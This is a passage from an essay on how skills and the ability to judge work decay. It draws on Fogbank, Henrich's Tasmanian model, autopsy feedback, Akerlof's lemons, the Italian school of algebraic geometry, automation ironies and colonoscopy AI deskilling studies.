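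Recovering the knowledge of how to make Fogbank took about eight years, seven of which the NNSA had planned for. Palladium's essay on collapse, which uses Fogbank as an example of how dysfunctional societies lose knowledge, says it took ten. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to fix Fogbank, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready while it waited.

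The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's statement that it never lost the recipe and had the usual difficulties of starting up a complex process, made worse by retirements. The Center read the audit as evidence of bad management, not of missing expertise. Management does explain much of the delay, since the new plant and the first warhead were both about a year late. But the agency had set aside two years to relearn the process because it knew it lacked the expertise, and any written recipe it had kept left out the impurity.

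With Fogbank, people lost the ability to make a material but kept much of their ability to judge it. The NNSA tested the new batches against its requirements, so it noticed that they were bad and kept looking for the reason. The NNSA says that the new Fogbank now meets its design requirements and is at least as good as the old. Nobody has checked this in a nuclear explosion, and the Navy had originally preferred Fogbank to a substitute because the old material had a record of successful nuclear tests.

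The same audit describes a clearer failure of judgement that got much less attention. While the NNSA was refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, it departed substantially from the tests it had agreed with the military. According to Air Force officials, the Air Force officer assigned to oversee the work lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so. The Air Force didn't object until the NNSA had finished most of its tests and was preparing for full production. Until then, the oversight post was filled and the Air Force had received no warning, which from a distance would have looked much the same as a project without problems.

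### How many learners a skill needs

The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, tried to explain how a whole population could lose a useful skill even though everybody wants to learn it from the best person available. He assumed that people usually end up somewhat worse than the person they copy, but that a few get lucky and do better. In the next generation, everyone copies the best of those. His equation is:

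change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

- **α** measures how far a typical learner falls short of their teacher. It is large for skills that are hard to copy.
- **β** measures how much learners differ from one another. A wider spread helps, because it produces more lucky improvements for others to copy.
- **N** is the number of learners who are in touch with one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The best of 1,000 people is likely to be better than the best of ten.
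- **0.577** is a mathematical constant (Euler's). It appears because Henrich used a lopsided bell curve, called a Gumbel distribution, whose average is slightly higher than its peak.

If α is 6 and β is 1, skill stays level with about 227 learners. With 1,000 learners, the average rises by about 1.5 per generation, but with 100 it falls by about 0.8. Harder skills have a higher α and need more people. If α is 8, skill rises by about 0.9 per generation among 4,000 learners and falls by about 0.5 among 1,000. A population that shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 can therefore keep improving at easy skills while losing hard ones. These values of α and β are only illustrations, and Henrich hoped that archaeologists would eventually estimate real ones by experiment.

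All of this assumes that learners can tell who is best. The equation also makes it possible to work out what happens if they can't, although the following step is a derivation from Henrich's model and not a result that he published. Learners who choose teachers at random will, on average, get an average teacher. They still lose what people normally lose in copying, but they gain nothing from the existence of better teachers. The ln N term disappears, and the change is:

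−6 + 0.577 = −5.4

This is the same as setting N = 1 in the equation, and it holds whether there are ten learners or ten million. Henrich makes a similar point when he explains the model, noting that a learner with only one person to copy will on average copy someone of average skill and end up less skilled than that person.

The term β ln N is therefore the benefit learners get from knowing whom to copy. With 1,000 learners it is about 6.9 per generation, enough to turn a loss of 5.4 into a gain of 1.5. If a share q of the learners pick the best teacher and the rest choose at random, the change in the first generation is −5.4 + 6.9q, which is negative when q is below about 79%. So a population of 1,000 could start losing a skill if slightly more than a fifth of its learners chose their teachers at random, even if the best teachers were as good as ever.

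The result would be worse if learners relied on a misleading sign of skill, such as fame. Henrich cites evidence that people copy those who are skilful, successful or prestigious, and these are often the same people. If the most famous teachers were worse than average, learners would do better to choose at random. Henrich also treats the ability to recognise skill as fixed. In fields where people learn to recognise good work by doing the work themselves, that ability would probably decline along with the skill, and each generation would be worse at choosing teachers than the last.

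In many crafts, such as fishing, this problem stays limited because anyone can see who catches the most. The danger is greater where only a skilled person can recognize skill.

### The Tasmanian case and its critics

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones vanished from sites all over the island about 3,800 years ago. Stone tools, however, got somewhat finer, which fits the prediction that easier skills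 can improve while harder ones decline.

Critics dispute both the facts and the explanation. Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave up fish and fitted clothing because they had better uses for their time, or because grease and ochre kept them warm enough. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, where conditions were similar but colder, used nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. Another suggestion is that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, so Tasmanians may never have fished much. Henrich says that this wouldn't explain why seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that his argument doesn't depend on the fish evidence. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a more recent review of the archaeology, which concludes that Tasmanian technology didn't become simpler overall. People stopped making simple bone tools,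 but they later made more complex things, including clothes and canoes.

Other objections concern the model. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites the anthropologist Dwight Read, who pointed to small populations with very complex tools, and Bentley and O'Brien, who found that population size matters much less under more realistic assumptions. Henrich (2006) defended the model and said that he meant "skill" to include knowledge. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, changed the assumptions about how skill varies and how carefully learners choose, and Henrich's results largely held up. But Vaesen and three archaeologists (2016) concluded that population size doesn't explain the changes found in the archaeological record, in Tasmania or elsewhere. Defenders reply that the critics overlooked research linking larger populations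 to more innovation.

Comparisons between living or recent societies have given mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) looked at 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex tools. Research on hunter-gatherers, who are a closer match for the Tasmanians, has not supported the same pattern.

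An experiment with paper planes bears more directly on how people choose whom to copy. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants learned from one, two or four earlier planes. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy, but only the groups that saw a single plane improved over time. Those groups did about as well as people who worked alone. The researchers suggest that seeing several planes at once may have overloaded people's memories, so they couldn't pick out and copy the best features. If so, having more teachers to choose from helps only when learners can make use of the choice.

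Population size may therefore have had little to do with what happened in Tasmania. The derivation about random teachers doesn't depend on that history, only on the assumption that learners usually fall short of their teachers and don't make up the difference by experimenting on their own. The paper planes are an exception, since anyone can fold one, throw it and try again. Learners have far fewer chances to do this with bridges and pension plans.

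### Restoring a tradition from books

Polanyi's claim that a disused art is altogether lost seems too strong. Fogbank came back after more than a decade, and readers have restored whole traditions from books, as Renaissance scholars did with classical learning. Enthusiasts have also revived fifteenth-century sword fighting. Modern clubs have no line of teachers going back to the original fighters, but they follow manuals that some of the old masters left and fight one another with blunt swords. If they misread an instruction, the move will often fail. Their bouts are a less reliable guide to how people fought when they could die, because a move that wins in a club might have been reckless in a duel.

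People have also relearned how to read Linear B, a Greek script that nobody could read for about three thousand years until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. Scholars then tested his decipherment on a tablet he hadn't used. His system gave the Greek word for tripod next to a drawing of a tripod, and words for "three-handled" and "four-handled" next to drawings of pots with those numbers of handles. The scholars could see that he was right without having inherited any skill in Linear B, although they did need to know Greek.

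Without a check like this, people can preserve the words of a text and still lose their meaning. Indian priests have recited the hymns of the Rigveda almost unchanged for about three thousand years. But by around the fifth century BC, scholars already disagreed about what many of the words meant, and one of them, Kautsa, argued that the hymns had no meaning.

The people who try to revive science in MacIntyre's story would probably do better than he imagined. They argue about phlogiston, which was supposed to leave a substance when it burned, but anyone with a good pair of scales can find out that metals get heavier when they burn. They could gradually relearn a good deal of chemistry by measuring things, but people who wanted to revive a lost morality could not test their ideas that way.

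Many kinds of judging fall between chemistry and ethics. A manual that calls one tea "brisk" and another "flat" won't teach a beginner much, just as "slightly proud" meant little to Ruth until she touched the wall. But if the beginner also had samples that skilled tasters had graded, they could taste one, guess its grade, look up the answer and taste it again. Ruth went through roughly the same steps, but the beginner wouldn't need a living teacher. Tea goes stale, but X-rays, manuscripts and photographs of cracked walls last much longer. A profession that kept such things with its verdicts on them might preserve more of its judgement than a textbook could, as long as it also kept the work it had rejected. Its successors would also learn its mistakes, unless they could find out which verdicts were wrong.

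## How standards fall while the judges are still in place

A profession's standards can slip while its most experienced members are still working, even if it trains its successors well and keeps its old cases. The judges may stop hearing how their verdicts turned out. Their idea of acceptable work may drift with the work they see, or careless people may be more successful than careful ones.

### Losing touch with results

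The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of experts. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman had studied people whose confident judgements were close to worthless. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed, and concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The field must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. An expert's confidence is not enough to justify trust, because people can feel confident when neither condition holds.

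A professional stock picker probably doesn't meet the first condition. A building inspector does, since some cracks predict collapse, but may not meet the second if nobody tells the inspector what later happened to the buildings.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a hospital doctor in the early twentieth century who was proud of his ability to spot patients about to develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients.

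Their conditions describe how people acquire a skill, so they don't directly show that trained judges lose it when the feedback stops. An experienced inspector might stay good for years on what she already knows. But she won't learn about faults in new materials, and her trainees will never meet the second condition.

Medicine has given up much of the feedback it once got from autopsies. In the late 1940s, American hospitals performed autopsies on about half of the patients who died in them. The body that accredits hospitals expected a rate of at least 20% until about 1970, when it dropped the requirement. The rate is now below 10%. In Britain, Turnbull, Osborn and Nicholas (2015) found that hospitals performed autopsies on 0.69% of adults who died in them in 2013, not counting autopsies that coroners ordered. Autopsies cost money, families may refuse them, and doctors often think scans have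 already shown what was wrong.

Autopsies still reveal mistakes in diagnosis. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues (2003) pooled 53 sets of autopsies and found that the typical set revealed a major missed diagnosis in 23.5% of cases. In 9%, the mistake had probably affected whether the patient survived. These figures overstate the error rate for patients in general, because doctors tend to request autopsies in puzzling cases. The researchers estimated that an American hospital that autopsied every patient who died would find major errors in about 8.4% of them, and errors that probably affected survival in about 4.1%.

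The same study found that major diagnostic errors fell by about a fifth per decade, and those that affected survival by about a third. So diagnosis improved even as autopsies declined, presumably because scans, biopsies and laboratory tests gave doctors other feedback, often while the patient was still alive. But the errors that remain are the ones those tests missed, and a doctor in a hospital without autopsies is unlikely to hear about them. Such a hospital would also find it hard to tell whether its diagnoses were getting worse.

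The philosopher Gillian Russell describes a field with much less feedback in *Epistemic Viciousness in the Martial Arts* (2010). Many students train for years in techniques meant to disable an attacker, but they practise on cooperative partners, almost never fight, and can't safely test whether a throat strike works. They rely on their teacher, who relied on an earlier teacher, and on stories about the founder of the style. Students are expected to show respect, and after ten years of training they have good reason to hope it wasn't wasted. Russell explains how bad beliefs can survive under these conditions, but her essay isn't a history and doesn't show that any style used to be better.

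Open contests can restore lost feedback. In 1993, the first Ultimate Fighting Championship matched fighters from different styles under very few rules, and Royce Gracie won three fights in one night with a form of jiu-jitsu based on ground grappling. Schools that teach his style already let students fight hard in training, because a student can give up before a joint lock does any damage. People don't always welcome such tests. When the mixed martial artist Xu Xiaodong beat a tai chi teacher in well under a minute in 2017, the Chinese Wushu Association condemned the fight. A defender of tai chi could fairly object that an unarmed one-on-one fight in a ring differs from an attack in the street. A field therefore needs to agree on what would count as a result before a contest can restore feedback.

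### When the threshold follows the work

Judges can also become more lenient without losing any skill, if their threshold for rejecting work moves. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, David Levari and colleagues (2018) moved people's thresholds by changing how often they saw one kind of example. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end throughout for one group, while for a second group that share fell from half to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rarer, the second group started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

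The threshold for calling a dot blue moved even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they told people to stay consistent and offered them money for it. It also moved when the blue dots became rare suddenly instead of gradually. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening, and when they acted as an ethics committee. As clearly unethical research proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the borderline ones.

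In these versions, standards got stricter. But Levari and colleagues also raised the share of blue dots from 6% to half, and people became less likely to call the same shade blue. If judges of real work behave like this, they will accept work they would once have called bad as bad work becomes more common, which is when strictness matters most.

It is hard to say how far this carries over. There is no correct boundary between blue and purple, so moving it isn't exactly a mistake, whereas a beam will either hold or fail. Feedback also seems to matter a great deal. Studies of visual search had found the opposite effect. In an experiment with simulated luggage, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed that feedback could reconcile the two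 results. People who learned after each answer whether it was right became less willing to call an unclear item a target as targets became rarer. Without feedback, people became more willing, as in the 2018 experiments.

Levari (2022) later argued that an older theory, range-frequency theory, could explain the effect and show how to remove it. According to this theory, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the best and worst they have seen, and partly by its rank among the others. Suppose an inspector sees buildings that would score between 40 and 90 out of 100, spread evenly, and rejects the worst fifth, which is everything below 50. If builders get worse and the scores slide to between 30 and 80, an inspector who fully adapts will reject everything below 40. Her records will show no change, because she still rejects one building in five, but she now passes buildings scoring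 between 40 and 50 that she would once have rejected.

Since warnings and money didn't help in the experiments, telling inspectors to be strict may not do much. Letting them compare new work with a fixed set of old examples would probably help more, because they wouldn't have to rely only on what they had seen recently.

### When careless work wins

Poor work can spread because it pays better, even if every judge stays as skilled and as strict as before. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how this can happen when sellers know how good their work is and buyers don't.

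Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A piece of work is worth its quality to the seller and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer, so every sale could leave both people better off. But at a price p, only sellers whose work is worth p or less will sell. The average quality on sale is then p/2, and a buyer will pay at most:

1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

Suppose the quality of work is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sellers value each piece at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality but can't judge it before buying. At any price p, only sellers whose work is of quality p or lower will sell, so the average piece on offer is worth 0.75p to buyers, which is less than the price. If buyers begin by offering 0.75, which is what the average piece is worth to them when everyone is selling, sellers with work better than 0.75 leave. The average quality falls to 0.375 and buyers lower their offer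 to about 0.56, so more sellers leave. This continues until nobody trades.

If the sellers can't judge quality either, they have no reason to withdraw their best work, because they don't know which it is. An average piece is worth 0.5 to its seller and 0.75 to a buyer, so they can trade at any price in between. The market looks healthy, but the price no longer depends on quality. Suppose careful work costs 0.3 to produce, careless work costs 0.1, and both sell for 0.6. The careless producer makes 0.5 on each piece and the careful one makes 0.3. Careless producers can therefore expand, and careful ones may drop checks that never seemed to earn them anything. Akerlof's model doesn't include this last step. In his case the market collapses, which people would notice more easily than a fall in quality while trade continues.

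Real markets often avoid the collapse. Eric Bond (1982) compared American pickup trucks bought used with similar trucks still owned by their first buyers, and found that the ones bought used needed no more repairs. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. A guarantee works if the buyer can eventually tell that the product has failed, so it would help someone buying a truck much more than someone buying pension advice.

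Scientific standards can fall without anyone being dishonest. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, most of them false, and can publish a new result only if it is positive. More effort per study means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Old laboratories close from time to time. The laboratories with the most successful publication records start new ones, which copy their methods with small random changes.

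The share of false hypotheses that a laboratory wrongly confirms is:

W ÷ [1 + (1 − W)e]

Here W is the share of true hypotheses that a laboratory detects, and e is its effort. With W at 0.8, a careful laboratory with an effort of 75 wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses, and a careless one with an effort of 1 wrongly confirms 67%. In the model, the careful laboratory also completes only about 63 studies in the time the careless one completes 100. If one hypothesis in ten is true, the careful laboratory will publish about 5 true findings and 3 false ones in that time, and the careless one will publish about 8 true findings and 60 false ones. Anyone who counts publications will prefer the careless laboratory, and so will anyone who counts true findings but ignores false ones.

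In the simulation, effort fell almost as low as it could go. Smaldino and McElreath then had laboratories repeat one another's studies, and a laboratory lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing if its result failed to replicate. The penalty slowed the decline but didn't stop it, because some careless laboratories always escaped it and did better than the careful ones. As evidence that something similar happens in practice, they collected 44 reviews of statistical power (a study's chance of detecting a real effect) in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 24% and hadn't improved over that period, even though methodologists kept complaining about it.

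The result depends on the assumptions. *The Natural Selection of Good Science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2021) models laboratories that can spend effort on theory to choose hypotheses more likely to be true. In this model, careful methods could survive even without replication. Neither model identifies which real fields are in trouble, but in both, the outcome depends on whom the field rewards. Scientists in a declining field may still be able to recognise a sound experiment, as long as they trained before the careless laboratories took over the teaching.

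### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Algebraic geometry studies shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as the circle x² + y² = 1. From the 1890s, Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques led a group of Italian mathematicians who sorted algebraic surfaces into families. The coordinates of these surfaces are complex numbers, which gives each surface four real dimensions, so nobody can picture one directly. Their classification was a breakthrough, and later mathematicians proved it again by other methods. But by the 1940s, mathematicians elsewhere were no longer sure which of the school's published theorems were true.

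In *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, an email to fellow researchers, Mumford (1994) told the story as many mathematicians know it. Castelnuovo was totally rigorous. Enriques left awkward special cases unproved but said so, and as far as Mumford knew, he never published anything false. Francesco Severi, the youngest of the three, began with brilliant and correct discoveries, but in the 1930s and 1940s he published books full of errors. On this account, the school picked up bad habits slowly, and the rest of the world didn't notice at first.

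Castelnuovo and Enriques had worked rather like experimental scientists. They constructed many surfaces in their heads, looked for shared properties, tested these on new examples and only then looked for a proof. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) quotes an 1889 paper in which Castelnuovo used a principle he couldn't prove. He thought this was acceptable because he told readers exactly what he had proved and what he had assumed.

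Enriques relied more on intuition. On a walk, his student Fabio Conforto said he couldn't see why a certain statement was true, and that the two of them had failed to prove it. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said that Conforto might as well claim not to see the dog. Someone with intuition as good as Enriques's can work comfortably this way, but colleagues who don't share that intuition have no way to check the claims.

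### Forty years of failed proofs

The school's best-known dispute concerned a central result called the fundamental theorem. Curves on a surface come in families. Roughly, the theorem is that the number of independent ways to move from one family to another equals the irregularity, a number calculated from the surface. Enriques published a proof in 1904, and Severi published another soon afterwards. Roth wrote in *Francesco Severi*, a 1963 obituary, that mathematicians generally accepted both proofs until 1921, when Severi himself noticed that neither was conclusive.

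In a later paper, which Mumford translated in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* (2011), Enriques explained the gap. He had shown in 1904 that there were enough directions in which a curve could start to move, but a curve that can start to move may be unable to go any further.

Meanwhile, Henri Poincaré had proved the theorem in 1910 with methods from analysis, so it was true even though the Italians' proofs were not sound. They wanted a proof from within geometry and kept trying. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) describes their later attempts. In 1938, Severi's former student Beniamino Segre published a proof that could not be repaired. In 1942, Enriques and Severi published rival proofs in the same Swiss journal, and both were wrong. In a 1945 letter, Enriques admitted the error in his proof and reported that Severi had found a radical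 error in his own while lecturing on it. Severi announced another proof in 1947. The dispute continued in print even after Enriques died in 1946, and Severi returned to the theorem in a 1958 treatise. According to David Mumford, nobody had an algebraic proof until 1960. Mumford set one out in full in a 1966 book.

Other fields of mathematics have accepted bad proofs too. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed out some configurations that Kempe had missed. They quickly agreed that Heawood was right. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that mathematicians can agree on an error like this when a proof contains enough detail for readers to trace the problem to a particular step. The Italian school had come to accept proofs without that much detail, so its members could argue for years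 about whether a gap mattered.

Poincaré's result may have made this worse. If the fundamental theorem had been false, somebody might have found a surface that contradicted it and looked for the mistake. Because it was true, the theories built on it kept working. Their success was evidence that the theorem was right, but it didn't show whether the geometers could still recognise a proof. Roth thought it lucky that nobody had questioned the theorem earlier, since important later work depended on it.

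Some of the school's other results were false. In 1934, Severi claimed that certain classes of points on a surface always form a space of finite dimension, and Mumford later showed that for many surfaces they don't. In 1946, Severi argued in print that a surface of degree six in ordinary three-dimensional space has at most 52 nodes, which are points like the tip of a double cone. Wolf Barth later constructed such a surface with 65. In a second email, Mumford (1994) recalled a published paper in which a mathematician called Morin claimed that all smooth cubic fourfolds, a kind of four-dimensional shape, are "rational", meaning that ordinary coordinates can describe almost all of their points. Mumford and Joe Harris saw at once that the paper had to be wrong, and one of Harris's students found the error.

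These cases matter because they don't depend on anyone's idea of rigour. A surface with 65 nodes has more than 52 by any standard. If the only evidence were unfinished proofs, a critic could say that they were good work by the standards of 1904, and that mathematicians of the 1950s were merely stricter than the Italians.

### What historians make of the decline

Most of the decline in standards from Castelnuovo to Severi happened within Severi's own career, and it was not steady. Ciliberto and Sallent del Colombo (2018), in *Francesco Severi*, found that before the First World War he published important theorems and proved them with reasonable care. They put the turning point at some appendices he wrote around 1915 and published in German in 1921, which were full of original ideas but contained many false statements. After the war, he conjectured more than he proved, which they blame on his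 growing self-confidence. Yet in the early 1930s he wrote a series of papers on complex analysis that they consider his most polished work of the period.

Castelnuovo and Enriques were also less careful than the common story suggests. In 1905, Castelnuovo built on Enriques's faulty proof without noticing the gap. In the 1930s, Enriques called his new argument fully rigorous, but Mumford later found that it lacked basic definitions. After Enriques died, Castelnuovo edited his last book and added a warning that the argument had many gaps. In *The Foundation of Algebraic Geometry from Severi to André Weil*, van der Waerden criticised the foundations of the whole school. He thought its concepts were ill-defined and its proofs insufficient.

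Severi seems to have kept the ability to spot a bad proof. He found the gap in 1921, and in the 1940s he found errors in Segre's proof and eventually in his own. According to MacTutor's biography *Francesco Severi*, he also often criticised his contemporaries for lacking rigour. The biography quotes two historians who think that he, perhaps more than any other major mathematician of his time, published "theorems" that were false or not quite true, and true ones whose proofs couldn't be repaired. It seems more likely that he held his own new work to a lower standard than that he lost the ability to spot errors, though a few episodes from one career can't settle it.

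Severi also became hard to contradict. In 1929 he became the only mathematician in Mussolini's new Academy of Italy, and ten years later the head of a new national institute for mathematics. Ciliberto and Sallent del Colombo report that Giovanni Giambelli, whose work mathematicians now respect, never got a university chair, partly because he had quarrelled with Severi. When Segre drafted a survey of Italian geometry in 1932, Severi told him he had underrated Severi's work and didn't understand the field well enough to judge it. The racial laws of 1938 then removed Jewish mathematicians from their posts. Among them were Enriques and Segre, two of the people best able to check Severi's proofs. Enriques complained that in 1942 the Swiss journal let Severi add a note to the exchange but refused to let Enriques add one.

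Some later mathematicians judged Severi more kindly. William Fulton wrote that if errors and gaps were grounds for ignoring Severi's work on one central topic, most of the later papers on it would have to be ignored too. Mumford, one of Severi's harshest critics, admitted that he had disproved Severi's 1934 claim using a method that came from Severi.

### How outsiders rebuilt the field

The people who repaired the subject had learned from the Italians but had tools the Italians lacked. When the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden came to Göttingen in 1924, he asked what Italian geometers meant by a "generic" point, a term they used for a typical point with no special properties but had never defined. With the algebra Emmy Noether was teaching there, he could construct a point that satisfies only the equations that every point of the shape satisfies. Readers could then check an argument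 about generic points line by line.

He did something similar for multiplicity, the number of times a solution counts. A line that just touches a circle, for example, meets it at one point that counts twice. Van der Waerden credits Severi with the first exact definition, in 1912, but Severi had left out a necessary assumption and hadn't proved that the definition always gave a single answer. By 1927, van der Waerden had proved Severi's claims under explicit assumptions. At a congress in Zurich in 1932, he asked Severi for a definition that worked for shapes that meet inside another shape. Severi gave him one the next day, and van der Waerden later proved that it had all the necessary properties.

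Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, wrote a survey of the Italian theory of surfaces in 1935 that explained which proofs of the fundamental theorem were incomplete and why. He later recalled that writing the book had driven him out of a geometric paradise, and he began to rebuild the subject on algebra. In 1939 and 1942, he published careful proofs that the sharp points and self-crossings of any algebraic surface can be removed. André Weil's *Foundations of Algebraic Geometry* (1946) then gave a general treatment of how shapes intersect, with weaker assumptions than van der Waerden had needed.

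The older style was still in use in the early 1950s, when a Belgian mathematician called Derwidué published a geometric proof that singular points can be removed in every dimension. Zariski set out its flaws in a review. AMS's *Zariski surgically dissecting a flawed proof* (2015) uses the review to argue that an expert can find a mistake in mathematics just by reading the page. That is true of a reader like Zariski, but the Italian geometers had also read one another's work, and without precise definitions they couldn't agree on what was missing.

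By then, mathematicians abroad had become openly sceptical. At the 1954 International Congress in Amsterdam, repeated objections stopped Severi from finishing his talk. De Toffoli and Fontanari attribute the objections to Pierre Samuel and Weil, while Ciliberto and Sallent del Colombo say that Samuel attacked Severi in Weil's presence. Severi had still not precisely defined the central idea of his theory.

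Mathematicians took much longer to sort the Italian school's good work from its bad than to decide not to trust the school. In the 1960s, Kunihiko Kodaira and a group around Igor Shafarevich reworked the classification of surfaces and found that Enriques had been essentially right. Mumford had learned as a student that the Italians were hopelessly stuck on the fundamental theorem. About 75 years after Enriques published his 1936 paper, Mumford went back to it and concluded that it contained a nearly complete proof of the theorem. He could fill in the missing steps with a theory that Alexander Grothendieck developed in the 1960s, well after Enriques's death.

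## What automated help does to people's own ability to check

People who have a machine to check work for them may stop checking it themselves, and then lose the practice they need to notice when the machine is wrong. The Italian geometers, by contrast, kept reading proofs while their standards slipped.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But an operator who only watches gets no practice at running the plant. Someone who used to bring a process smoothly to a new level may now overshoot repeatedly, without knowing whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was clumsy. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

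Bainbridge expected knowledge to fade along with manual skill, because people remember best what they use often. The problem didn't show in the first automated plants, because their operators had previously run plants by hand. She warned that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills.

Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

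### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with capable autopilots for decades. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

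Gan and Gan, who cite this study, also cite a 1998 research review which found that people lose unused cognitive skills faster than unused physical ones. Judging work is much more like spotting a failed instrument than holding an aircraft level, so it is probably among the skills that fade sooner.

Recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. When Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach, how much they had flown recently predicted their performance better than their total flying experience or the time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found a similar link. Neither study assigned pilots to practise more or less, so the link may partly reflect that pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often.

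### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors worked without such a tool after getting used to one.

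Four Polish clinics installed the AI in late 2021. After that, it was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before installation with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

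The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of clinics that never got the tool. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the clinics took on patients from their waiting lists instead. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in that period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients in the two periods also differed somewhat, but the fall was about as large after adjusting for age and sex.

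Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, tools like this raise detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had got worse but their patients were much the same, the AI should have made up for the loss. Either it helped unusually little in these clinics, or something else lowered both rates, such as patients having fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them do worse without it than they did before they first used it.

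The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women accounted for about two thirds of the fall. The clinic with the highest rate beforehand fell the most. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

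Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers suspect that people who come to rely on a tool are less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a serious problem for patients, but doctors could probably fix it faster than they could relearn how to recognise an adenoma. The data can't show whether the doctors lost skill or just motivation and focus, because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so we can't calculate the share of adenomas the doctors caught without the tool.

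Other researchers have been cautious about the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was to blame (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats the result as an early signal from a single before-and-after study.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a study in Norway, found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% afterwards.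 The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their starting rate.

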